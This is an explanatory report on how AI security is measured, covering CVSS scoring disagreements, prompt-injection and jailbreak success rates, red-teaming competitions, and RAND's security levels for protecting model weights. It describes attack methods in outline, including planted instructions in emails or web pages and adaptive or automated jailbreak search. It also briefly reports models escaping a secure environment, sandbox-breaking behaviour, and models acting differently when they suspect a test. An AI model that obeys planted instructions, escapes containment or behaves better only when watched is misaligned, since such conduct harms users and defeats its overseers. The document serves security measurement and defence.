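To test whether scorers agree, Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each from a set of eight. They chose common types of flaw and concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, three inputs that experts had told them caused arguments.

Participants did worst on Scope. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers examined it, about 60 per cent chose Unchanged and 40 per cent Changed, and the statistical measure of agreement was close to zero. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Scope also contributed more than any other input to the difference between the two EchoLeak scores. Participants did little better on User Interaction for code planted on a web page, where 58 per cent gave the same answer as FIRST's examples.

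Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored the first time, and 68 per cent of them gave at least one flaw a different severity. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43 per cent) changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30 per cent of the participants had never read them.

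The study probably overstates everyday disagreement, because the researchers looked for difficult inputs and participants worked alone from short descriptions. At work, more than half of the participants always or often have a colleague review their scores. Still, one comment suggests that a scorer can decide on a rating first and then choose formula inputs that produce it. A participant who thought a missing browser protection deserved a Low score chose Physical as the attack vector to get one.

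A larger and newer study, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026), compared the NVD's version 3.1 scores with those of the companies and other bodies that issue entries in the catalogue. The two scores differed for about 61 per cent of the roughly 44,000 flaws in the main analysis. They were more likely to differ when the issuing body published before the NVD, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

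Zhang and colleagues' regression suggests that software vendors score higher, relative to the NVD, than independent researchers do. The paper also concludes that vendors who disagree with the NVD tend to score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD does, but the regression doesn't quite support this. The 1.2 points compare vendors with other kinds of organisation, and the model's starting value of about −1.5 more than cancels them.

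The same study grouped flaws with identical descriptions, weakness types and affected products. Microsoft had given different vectors to flaws in the same group in 75 of its 159 groups, and the NVD had done so in 62 of its 159. Some of this variation is legitimate, because a vendor may know details that the public description leaves out, and a product with an extra protection switched on may deserve a lower score than the same code elsewhere. Agreement has also improved since 2025. But a one-point gap between two findings is weak evidence that one is worse, especially if different people scored them. A report that prints the full vector at least lets readers see which choice produced the score.

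### Where CVSS fits AI flaws badly

CVSS has no input for how often an attack works. The nearest is Attack Complexity, which is either Low or High, and Low means that the attacker can expect repeatable success. The attack on ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time fits neither value well. An attack that works once in fifty attempts gets the same value as one that works nine times in ten if both count as High. If EchoLeak's scorers had chosen High because the attack sometimes failed, Microsoft's score would have dropped from 9.3 to 7.5 and the NVD's from 7.5 to 5.9.

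A second difficulty is that the base score describes qualities of a flaw that stay the same wherever the software runs, while the harm from a flaw in an AI agent depends largely on the tools and data that each customer connects. Suppose a planted instruction can hijack an assistant over the network, without a login or any action by the user. If the assistant can only alter a harmless summary, the flaw scores 5.3. If it can read every file, change records and shut down services, the same flaw scores 9.8, even with scope rated Unchanged. CVSS lets customers adjust the score for their own systems, but only 55 per cent of the participants in Wunder's study used any of the optional scores at work.

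A flaw can also cause harm by misleading a person. If an attacker makes the alert-sorting assistant described earlier downgrade a serious incident, a scorer could record only a small loss of integrity, though the mistake might let a break-in go undetected. CVSS also lowers the score when a person has to take part, on the assumption that people are an obstacle to the attacker. That assumption is reasonable when the victim must click on a suspicious link, but less so when a trusted assistant can give the victim convincing bad advice.

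### Scales designed for AI

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS uses a flaw's technical severity as a baseline and raises the score to reflect how the agent's abilities amplify the flaw.

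To measure those abilities, the scorer gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. OWASP includes the agent's freedom to act without human approval, the reach of its tools, its memory between sessions, and its ability to take on different users' permissions and to modify itself. The other factors are its use of natural language, its awareness of context, the variability of its behaviour, the difficulty of auditing its decisions and its dealings with other agents. These scores are used to calculate an Agentic AI Risk Score. According to Spektion's *AI Security*, AIVSS combines this with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score, a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor.

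AIVSS takes an agent's tools into account, so the same planted instruction would get a different score in a read-only assistant than in one that can make payments. But its ten factors describe the agent, so two flaws in the same agent get the same ratings on them. Variable behaviour raises the risk score, although it may also make a particular attack less reliable. The scorer also has to make ten new judgements on top of a CVSS score that people already disagree about. Scoring EchoLeak faced a practical obstacle too, because INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database last modified in August 2025, listed the version 4.0 score as still pending.

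Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates flaws in words rather than numbers. It sorts them by type, such as manipulating a model's answers or tampering with the model itself. The rating for a prompt injection depends mainly on what the attacker gains and how much the victim has to do. That probably explains why Microsoft rated the business chat leak Critical despite its CVSS score of 7.5, since the attacker could obtain confidential data without a login or any action by the victim. Scorers have fewer choices to make under this system, so they may agree more often. However, Microsoft is rating its own products, and outsiders can't recalculate a verbal rating as they can a CVSS score.

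Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose that the client and testers define failure before the test, based on the system's purpose. A deviation is low if the output is wrong but harmless, medium if it misleads a user reversibly, and high if it leads to an unauthorised action, a delayed response or material harm. The rating also depends on the system's authority and any other safeguards. EchoLeak would be high because Copilot sent out data without permission. The alert assistant is harder to rate because an analyst it misleads can later reopen the incident, which suggests medium, but the response has been delayed, which suggests high.

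The paper's requirements for evidence are more useful than its three levels. Testers must report the number of trials, the success rate, the test conditions and, where a person was involved, how the output affected that person's judgement. They must also say how far they got. A "confirmed" penetration is one where they showed the whole path from attacker to harm, and a "conditional" one works only under particular settings. If they could influence the model but caused no defined harm, the result is a "behavioural susceptibility". Two further outcomes cover ordinary errors with no feasible attack and tests that found nothing. Unlike a single CVSS number, this system separates the strength of the evidence from the seriousness of the harm.

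### Capping the score at what testers demonstrated

dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, proposes a rule against exaggerated findings, a particular risk when an AI system writes the report. The tester first computes the CVSS 3.1 score, with evidence for each input. The demonstrated severity is then either that score or a cap, whichever is lower. The cap is 6.9 if the tester only reached the flawed component, 8.9 if the tester read data, and 9.4 if the tester changed data. It rises to 10 for someone who ran their own code or crossed into another system with high impact throughout. The report records the potential severity separately, so that a tester who sensibly refrains from destroying a database doesn't make the flaw look harmless.

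If EchoLeak counts only as reading data, the cap lowers Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.9 and leaves the NVD's at 7.5. Both scores are then High, and the gap between them narrows from 1.8 points to 1.4. But Microsoft also rated the integrity impact Low, and if steering Copilot's answers counts as changing data, the cap is 9.4 and Microsoft's score stays at 9.3. The cap therefore depends on the integrity rating, a judgement on which Microsoft and the NVD disagreed.

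A flaw that only exposes data can't score above 8.6 in version 3.1, so the 8.9 cap lowers a score only when the vector includes some further harm. The lowest cap, 6.9, has no effect in the paper's worked example, a database error with no data extracted. The paper enters None for all three kinds of impact and describes the result as a low base score, but the formula gives zero.

There is also little evidence that the rule works in practice. Dos Santos tested his own software on a deliberately vulnerable website. The software produced 27 findings with severity labels, but none included a CVSS vector. He discloses the conflict of interest and describes this part as partially implemented.

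The separate potential score is the better part of the proposal. CAISI at first believed that nobody could exploit the two software flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent, so a demonstrated score alone would have put them near the bottom of the list. A high potential score would have given the team a reason to look again, as it did, before an attacker worked out how to combine them.

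## How attacks on a model's behaviour are scored

Severity scales rate a single flaw, but testers who attack a model's behaviour usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. This rate is easy to misread because it depends on what the testers count. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems, once invited people to attack 50 AI agents. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that the participants succeeded against every agent, but in only about one in 25 chats. The success rate was therefore 100 per cent when counted by agent and about 4 per cent when counted by chat.

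### Tries and targets

The 4 per cent is the rate per attempt, meaning the share of attempts that succeeded. The 100 per cent is the rate per target, meaning the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeded. A target can be a whole agent, as here, or one goal in one setting, such as making a particular email assistant forward an invoice. The rate per attempt matters most when an attacker sends the same trap to thousands of people, while the rate per target matters more when the attacker wants something from one company and can keep trying.

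The share of attempts that succeed can be much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts at each scenario against Beam, Reflection's language model. In areas such as hacking and prompt injection, individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

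The link between the two rates is simple if every target is equally weak and each try is independent of the others. If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1 per cent and 200 tries, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

Targets are rarely equally weak. Suppose 5 per cent of them break on one try in five, and the rest never break. The average success rate per attempt is 1 per cent (0.05 × 0.20). After 200 tries on each target, the attacker has broken nearly all of the weak ones, so the success rate per target is about 5 per cent.

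| Tries per target | Broken if all targets are equally weak | Broken if only 5% of targets are weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 5% |

If an attack succeeds on an average of 1 per cent of attempts, the share of targets broken after 200 tries can be anywhere from 1 to 87 per cent, depending on how weakness is spread across targets. For any given average, the share is highest when all targets are equally weak. In this example it is lowest, at 1 per cent, when 1 per cent of targets break every time and the others never do.

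Real results fall between the extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model 4.7 per cent of the time, rising to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. If all the targets had been equally weak, the formula would give 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100. Probably some targets were much harder to breach than others, and more than a third withstood all 100 attempts.

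A success rate also depends on what the testers divided by. In one test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported successes as a share of attacks. A reader who noticed only the "100 attempts" might mistake the result for the share of environments where at least one attack succeeded, which could be much higher.

### Comparing like with like

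Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two attack success rates makes sense only if both estimate the same quantity and each is a valid measurement of it.

Published research often fails the first condition. One paper reported that its attack method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31 per cent for a rival method. But the new method got 392 tries at each request and the rival got one. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

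They also tested repetition alone, without any attack method. They put 160 plain requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. The model complied at least once with 83 per cent of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 attack methods had scored 88 per cent on that model with about 50 tries, and many of the others had scored below 60 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, a new attack method should at least beat plain repetition before anyone calls it effective.

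The choice of requests can distort a success rate just as badly. The 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and there is nothing wrong with answering it. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, clearly wouldn't in two, and was borderline in the other seven. The original study had treated a success rate above 80 per cent in this category as a failure of two OpenAI models' safeguards.

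The number of targets in a test is sometimes unclear. Reflection AI describes its biological weapons test as 50 scenarios, each with one subject area, but the counts it gives for the subject areas add up to 150.

A success rate also doesn't show how much harm the answers could do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, point out that a model can look safe because it knows little. In their tests, two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each complied with fewer than 15 per cent of dangerous chemistry requests. But Claude answered 55 per cent of a set of chemistry questions correctly and Gemini 45 per cent, so Claude would probably be more useful to an attacker who got past the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues ask companies to report both what a model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold.

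### Who judges success

Scoring an attack means deciding whether it worked. When the target is an agent, a program can often check whether the agent took the forbidden action, for instance by looking for an email it forwarded. Written answers are harder to score because the judge must decide whether an answer would really help someone do harm. Testers usually have another language model judge these answers, since there are too many for people to read.

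Judges make two kinds of mistake. Let h be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, and a the true success rate. On average, the measured rate is then:

h × a + f × (1 − a)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give in to exactly half of the attacks. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both models, yet it scores one at 46 per cent and the other at 60 per cent because it makes different mistakes on each. This happens if, on the first model, the judge recognises 76 per cent of real successes and counts 16 per cent of failures as successes (0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46). On the second model, the shares are 90 and 30 per cent (0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60).

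This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges often misclassified one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. Testers can estimate h and f and correct the measured rate by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model.

False alarms distort the measured success rate most when few attacks work. If 1 per cent of attacks work, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of them but also counts 1 per cent of the failures as successes, the measured rate is 1.9 per cent and more than half of the recorded successes are false. When the rate is low, there are few recorded successes, so people can read them all.

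Reflection AI checked the judge that sorts Beam's answers into categories such as refusals and attempts to comply. Three people labelled each of 600 answers from various models, and the judge agreed with the majority 91.5 per cent of the time. The labellers disagreed with each other fairly often, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their score rose to 0.8 once Reflection merged outright refusals with answers that steered the user towards something safe. The judge's agreement rate is respectable, but it is an average and can hide differences between models like the one that produced the 46 and 60 per cent figures.

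### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Some tests use the same prepared attack on every model. Others use an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach according to how the model responds. A model can do very well on the first kind of test and very badly on the second.

Reflection AI tried one fixed prompt injection on Beam and ten other models whose weights anyone can download. The attack worked at most 0.2 per cent of the time on each of three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, tested the same three models with an adaptive attacker that had 150 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 95 per cent of the scenarios against Kimi K3 and 99 per cent against each of the other two.

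Adaptation and the number of tries probably explain much of the gap, but the scenarios differed too. Most of the planted instructions in Google DeepMind's test were harmless and irrelevant, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a task about booking a tutor, so a model couldn't reject them for being dangerous. Reflection AI acknowledges that its figures cover a single fixed attack, not attackers who adapt.

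A model's score also depends on the attacker's skill. When three older Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, a new Google model, it withstood 150 tries in every scenario. Another copy of Argon broke 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries and 34 within the full budget of 320. At a steady pace it would have broken about 26, which suggests that the attacker was learning as it went, though with only 100 scenarios some of the difference may be luck. A model's score can therefore get worse as attackers improve, even if the model stays the same.

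The number of messages in a conversation can also change how models rank. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the two tests ranked them differently.

An attack that scores zero in testing may still succeed occasionally. In one test, Reflection's attack on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed in all 949 trials, so its true success rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent. (With no successes in n trials, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3 divided by n.) That limit doesn't apply to other attacks. A low score can also mean that the model completes few tasks of any kind. Only 4.6 per cent of attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded in one of Reflection's tests, but the model completed just 22 per cent of its ordinary tasks there even without an attack. Good reports therefore also give the success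 rate on ordinary tasks.

### The Gray Swan competition

Competitions provide many adaptive human attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on one that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI developers, with $40,000 in prizes. In each of 41 scenarios, a user had given an agent an ordinary task, and the participant controlled one piece of material the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. To win, the participant usually had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

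The organisers hid the names of the 13 models. After removing duplicates, they had 271,588 attempts from 464 people, and 8,648 of those attempts (about 3 per cent) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37. More capable models were slightly more resistant on average, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance.

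The Opus 4.5 result shows again how uneven targets can be. About 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios comes to roughly 320 each. If all the scenarios had been equally weak, a rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt would have broken about 30 of them instead of 13. (Participants chose where to spend their time, so uneven effort probably explains part of the difference.)

The ranking of the models is more reliable than their attack success rates. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the ranking stayed much the same throughout. The rates also depend on who took part, because a beginner's failed attempts lower them as much as an expert's. The paper describes its rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to a single planted message, since participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. That seems too strong, because a more skilled or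 patient attacker might succeed more often. Some comparisons are also slightly unfair, because three of the models couldn't process images and so skipped the eight scenarios in which an agent operates a screen. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had a particularly high success rate in those scenarios, at 16.2 per cent.

The organisers then saved 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all the models. Of these, 2.5 per cent worked on Opus 4.5, 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL, an Alibaba model. Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not the reverse. The 44 saved attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's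 *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how the models follow instructions.

This pattern affects any test that reuses old attacks. A collection gathered mostly from weak models will make a strong model look almost immune, and Dziemian and colleagues say most of theirs came from weak models. Saved attacks are also unreliable, since many failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had beaten. Gray Swan has held several more rounds in 2026, but it planned new scenarios for each one, so a lower attack success rate in a later round wouldn't prove that models had improved.

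### Scoring by cost and time

Developers can often only make a jailbreak harder, so some testers measure how much effort one takes. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains how its ranking, launched in July, measures that effort in money. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built a toolkit that automatically recombines them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The score is how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

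| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for every domain tested, $24 for hacking alone |

If one candidate jailbreak in 30 is universal and testing each candidate costs $2, for example, an attacker should expect to spend about $60 to find one. If the testers find none, they can only estimate a minimum cost, which depends on how long they searched. The $14,000 is such a minimum, so it can't show which of the top two models is stronger or how much more a successful attack would cost.

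The price also depends on how "universal" is defined. A jailbreak that works on 70 per cent of requests doesn't count, though it could be just as useful to an attacker who needs one particular answer. OpenAI's bounty uses a different definition, which requires answers to all five of its questions, so prices under the two definitions aren't comparable.

FAR.AI acknowledges that its leaderboard is not a comprehensive assessment of a developer's safeguards, since it tested a representative set of attacks and deliberately held some back. This weakens the good results more than the bad ones, because the top two models might fail against attacks that FAR.AI didn't try, whereas the jailbreaks it found for Grok 4.5 did work. A developer with a poor result could still object to the limited coverage, but a better defence would be evidence that it spots and bans attackers before they finish searching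 for jailbreaks.

The prices may well be too high, because they assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also argues that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will try another, so overall safety depends heavily on the weakest leading model. This argument is persuasive as long as the weakest model has enough knowledge to be dangerous.

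Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers already block in products on the market, so a model that meets the standard may still be insecure.

Testers can also count the hours skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak. This may be closer to the threat from a capable attacker, because people can invent approaches that no toolkit contains. But the result depends on who the experts are, how well they know the model and what access they have, and one lucky idea can reduce it sharply. Total testing time is a different measure. For example, Reflection AI reports that two outside firms spent 1,500 hours red-teaming Beam, but that figure doesn't measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

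### What system cards report

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards include results of prompt injection tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Claude Opus 5 card, which compares several companies' models on one benchmark.

| Model | Developer | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
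|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

These figures are reasonably comparable because they come from the same benchmark, with the same number of attempts allowed. However, Anthropic published them, and its own models take the top four places. After the 2025 competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks made on that developer's models. If a developer trains a new model on attacks like those in the benchmark, the model may do better on the benchmark than against a new attacker. An independent test with new attacks would show how much of Anthropic's lead is real.

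The benchmark is quite small, with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. One scenario out of 28 is 3.6 per cent, so the 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 can't be a simple count of broken scenarios and is presumably an average over many sets of 15 attacks. TechFeed adds that this benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had become nearly perfect. The 4.7 per cent for a single attack on Opus 4.5 dates from before the change, so comparing it with Opus 5's 0.2 per cent doesn't show that the newer model is more than 20 times as resistant.

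Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon also draws on the Gray Swan competition. According to the Google DeepMind paper's summary, attacks saved from the competition succeed less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This figure is comparable with Anthropic's 0.2 per cent for a single attempt on Opus 5 only if both companies used the same attacks and settings. Neither figure is comparable with the 34 per cent of scenarios in which an adaptive attacker with 320 tries succeeded against Argon. For that test, Google DeepMind also switched off the extra protections it normally puts around Gemini.

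The same model can score very differently in different products. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them, so the safeguards helped but still let a persistent attacker through more often than not.

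The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a fair sample, the true success rate of such attacks would probably be below about 2.3 per cent. This is a very good result, but the test is too small to show that Anthropic has solved the problem.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), these two said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model said so. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model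 is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured success rate of attacks on it could be too low, even if the testers count correctly.

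## How a whole company's defences are judged

Severity scores and attack success rates describe single flaws or single models, but a government worried about stolen model weights needs to know whether a particular attacker could get into the company and take them. A list of findings is a poor guide to that. Two modest flaws that together give access to the weights are more dangerous than forty on a marketing site, although the longer list looks worse. A list also doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed an intruder, or what the security staff would have done next.

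### Scoring against a goal

A red-team exercise tests a company's defences more directly because the attackers have something specific to steal. The company can record whether the attackers reached it, how quickly and by how many routes, when the defenders noticed, and whether the defenders expelled them.

The scorecard below and the company it describes are invented. The testers' goal was to copy a dummy file that the company had placed beside its real model weights. They had eight weeks to try from each of three starting points.

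| Starting point (invented example) | Goal reached? | Routes found | Time to reach the file | Defenders noticed | Intruders expelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no access | No | 0 | Never reached | Day 3 | Yes, on day 4 and after each later attempt |
| Stolen login of an ordinary employee | Yes | 2 | 9 days | Day 12 | On day 13, but they returned by the second route |
| Engineer who works with the weights | Yes | 1 | 5 hours | Never | No |

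Averaging the rows into one grade would hide the most useful finding, that this company can keep strangers out but can't stop its own engineers. Even the good result in the first row is fragile, because a stranger who tricks one employee into revealing a password then has the access described in the second row. In that row, the defenders closed the stolen account and thought they had finished, but they had missed the other route.

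How much damage a thief can do in the three days between the theft and its discovery depends on how fast data can leave the company's network. If the real weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries 100 megabytes a second, a thief can copy them all in less than three hours. If the company limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the thief has only 3 per cent of the file after three days. A test with a tiny dummy file would not show this difference, so the testers should either use a file of realistic size or measure how fast data can leave.

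An exercise is also a single trial, so if the testers fail, that shows only that this team didn't find a route in eight weeks. To say which real attackers the company could resist, testers need a way to rank attackers.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual ranking in AI security comes from a RAND (2024) report on protecting model weights from theft. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system could probably stop. For each level, it lists measures that a company would need, including tests, on top of those for the levels below.

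| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Testing at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | The company's own staff look for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | An accredited outside firm tests the system before anyone considers it secure; the company also runs a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and malicious employees | Continuous penetration testing, plus an elite outside team with ample funding, the source code and employee logins |
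| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | A red team experienced with foreign intelligence services; repeated attempts to get the weights out from inside |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for crucial flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 specialists and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. The specialists estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. A protective measure generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond the first three classes but feasible for at least one of the top two. A company moving from SL3 to SL4 therefore has to defend against new kinds of attack as well as strengthen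 its existing defences.

A company that claims to be "at SL3" may mean that it has installed the listed measures, or that it can stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company could install almost everything on the SL3 list and still have its weights stolen because somebody left a copy on a less secure server.

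Red-team testing is the main way to check whether the measures work together. At SL3, the company must have two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 eight. The testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer gives way, the whole system fails. The invented company would fall short of SL3 on its third row alone, because SL3 covers attacks by malicious employees.

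Testing can also expose a measure that exists but is too weak. One of the SL3 options lets researchers run any code on the weights as long as total output stays below a limit, for example 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. RAND also suggests, as an example, a quota of one gigabyte a month per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. These examples conflict for a one-terabyte model, because the limit would be 10 gigabytes a year, but one researcher's quota would allow 12 gigabytes and fifty quotas would allow 600.

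A thief may not need the whole file, because a compressed copy or part of the model might be enough. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. An intruder who controlled all fifty accounts could then take 100 gigabytes in two months. A tester who measured how much data could leave would find this weakness, but an auditor who only checked that an output limit existed would miss it.

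At SL4, a company must continually test whether anything can get out of the secure environment that holds its model weights. Software placed alongside the weights keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet, while people search by hand for less obvious ways out. A company needs both, because a program that only repeated known methods would probably have missed the previously unknown flaw through which OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026.

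The top levels are the hardest to test. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job applicants, but a hired firm can't lawfully extort an engineer as a test. It is also unlikely to have a state's stock of undisclosed software flaws. Withstanding the firm's attack is therefore good evidence that a company can keep out criminals, but much weaker evidence that it can keep out intelligence agencies. Estimating the cost of a break-in, as FAR.AI does for jailbreaks, wouldn't help much either, because a state that already has the tools can reuse them cheaply.

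The specialists disagreed most about these levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The scale also covers only the theft of weights. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the research behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a parallel set of five levels for techniques and design knowledge, and lists 44 methods of attack. Some of these secrets can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, which a limit on outgoing data wouldn't prevent. RAND calls this framework descriptive rather than prescriptive, so it too is a way of thinking about protection, not a test that a company can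 pass.

### What AI companies claim

AI companies tend to describe their security in their own terms. Google DeepMind came closest to using the scale in 2025, when it claimed SL2 but didn't show how it had checked. Anthropic said the same year that its weights were well protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. That sounds like SL3, but Anthropic excluded from this claim employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. This matters because an outsider who takes over such an employee's account gets the same access. OpenAI said it had reduced the risk sufficiently, but didn't say against which attackers. xAI claimed to be secure against motivated attackers who don't work for a state, but gave outsiders no way to check.

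By 2026 the companies were publishing more about their security measures. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from that year, draws on Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, which describes two controls close to SL4. One allows only approved programs to run. The other limits how much data can leave, but Anthropic enforces it in the network, whereas SL4 calls for a limit built into the hardware. An intruder who took over the network equipment might be able to remove a limit set there. Anthropic has also published a roadmap that, according to the essay, shows a wide gap between the company's present security and where it wants to be in about a year. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them.

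The essay puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 overall. This is a reasonable guess from the outside, but the essay cites no red-team results to support it. Anthropic's report is evidence that the company has installed some of the right measures, but not that a skilled team tried to steal the weights and failed. Basic practice also seems uneven. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which would already break the rules for SL2.

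### Whether security is keeping up

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that security at these companies lags behind what their models can do. It cites a UK government assessment that models' abilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. It also says the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. On this view, if SL3 was barely adequate for last year's models, it is inadequate for models that could help a thief attack power grids or design a pathogen.

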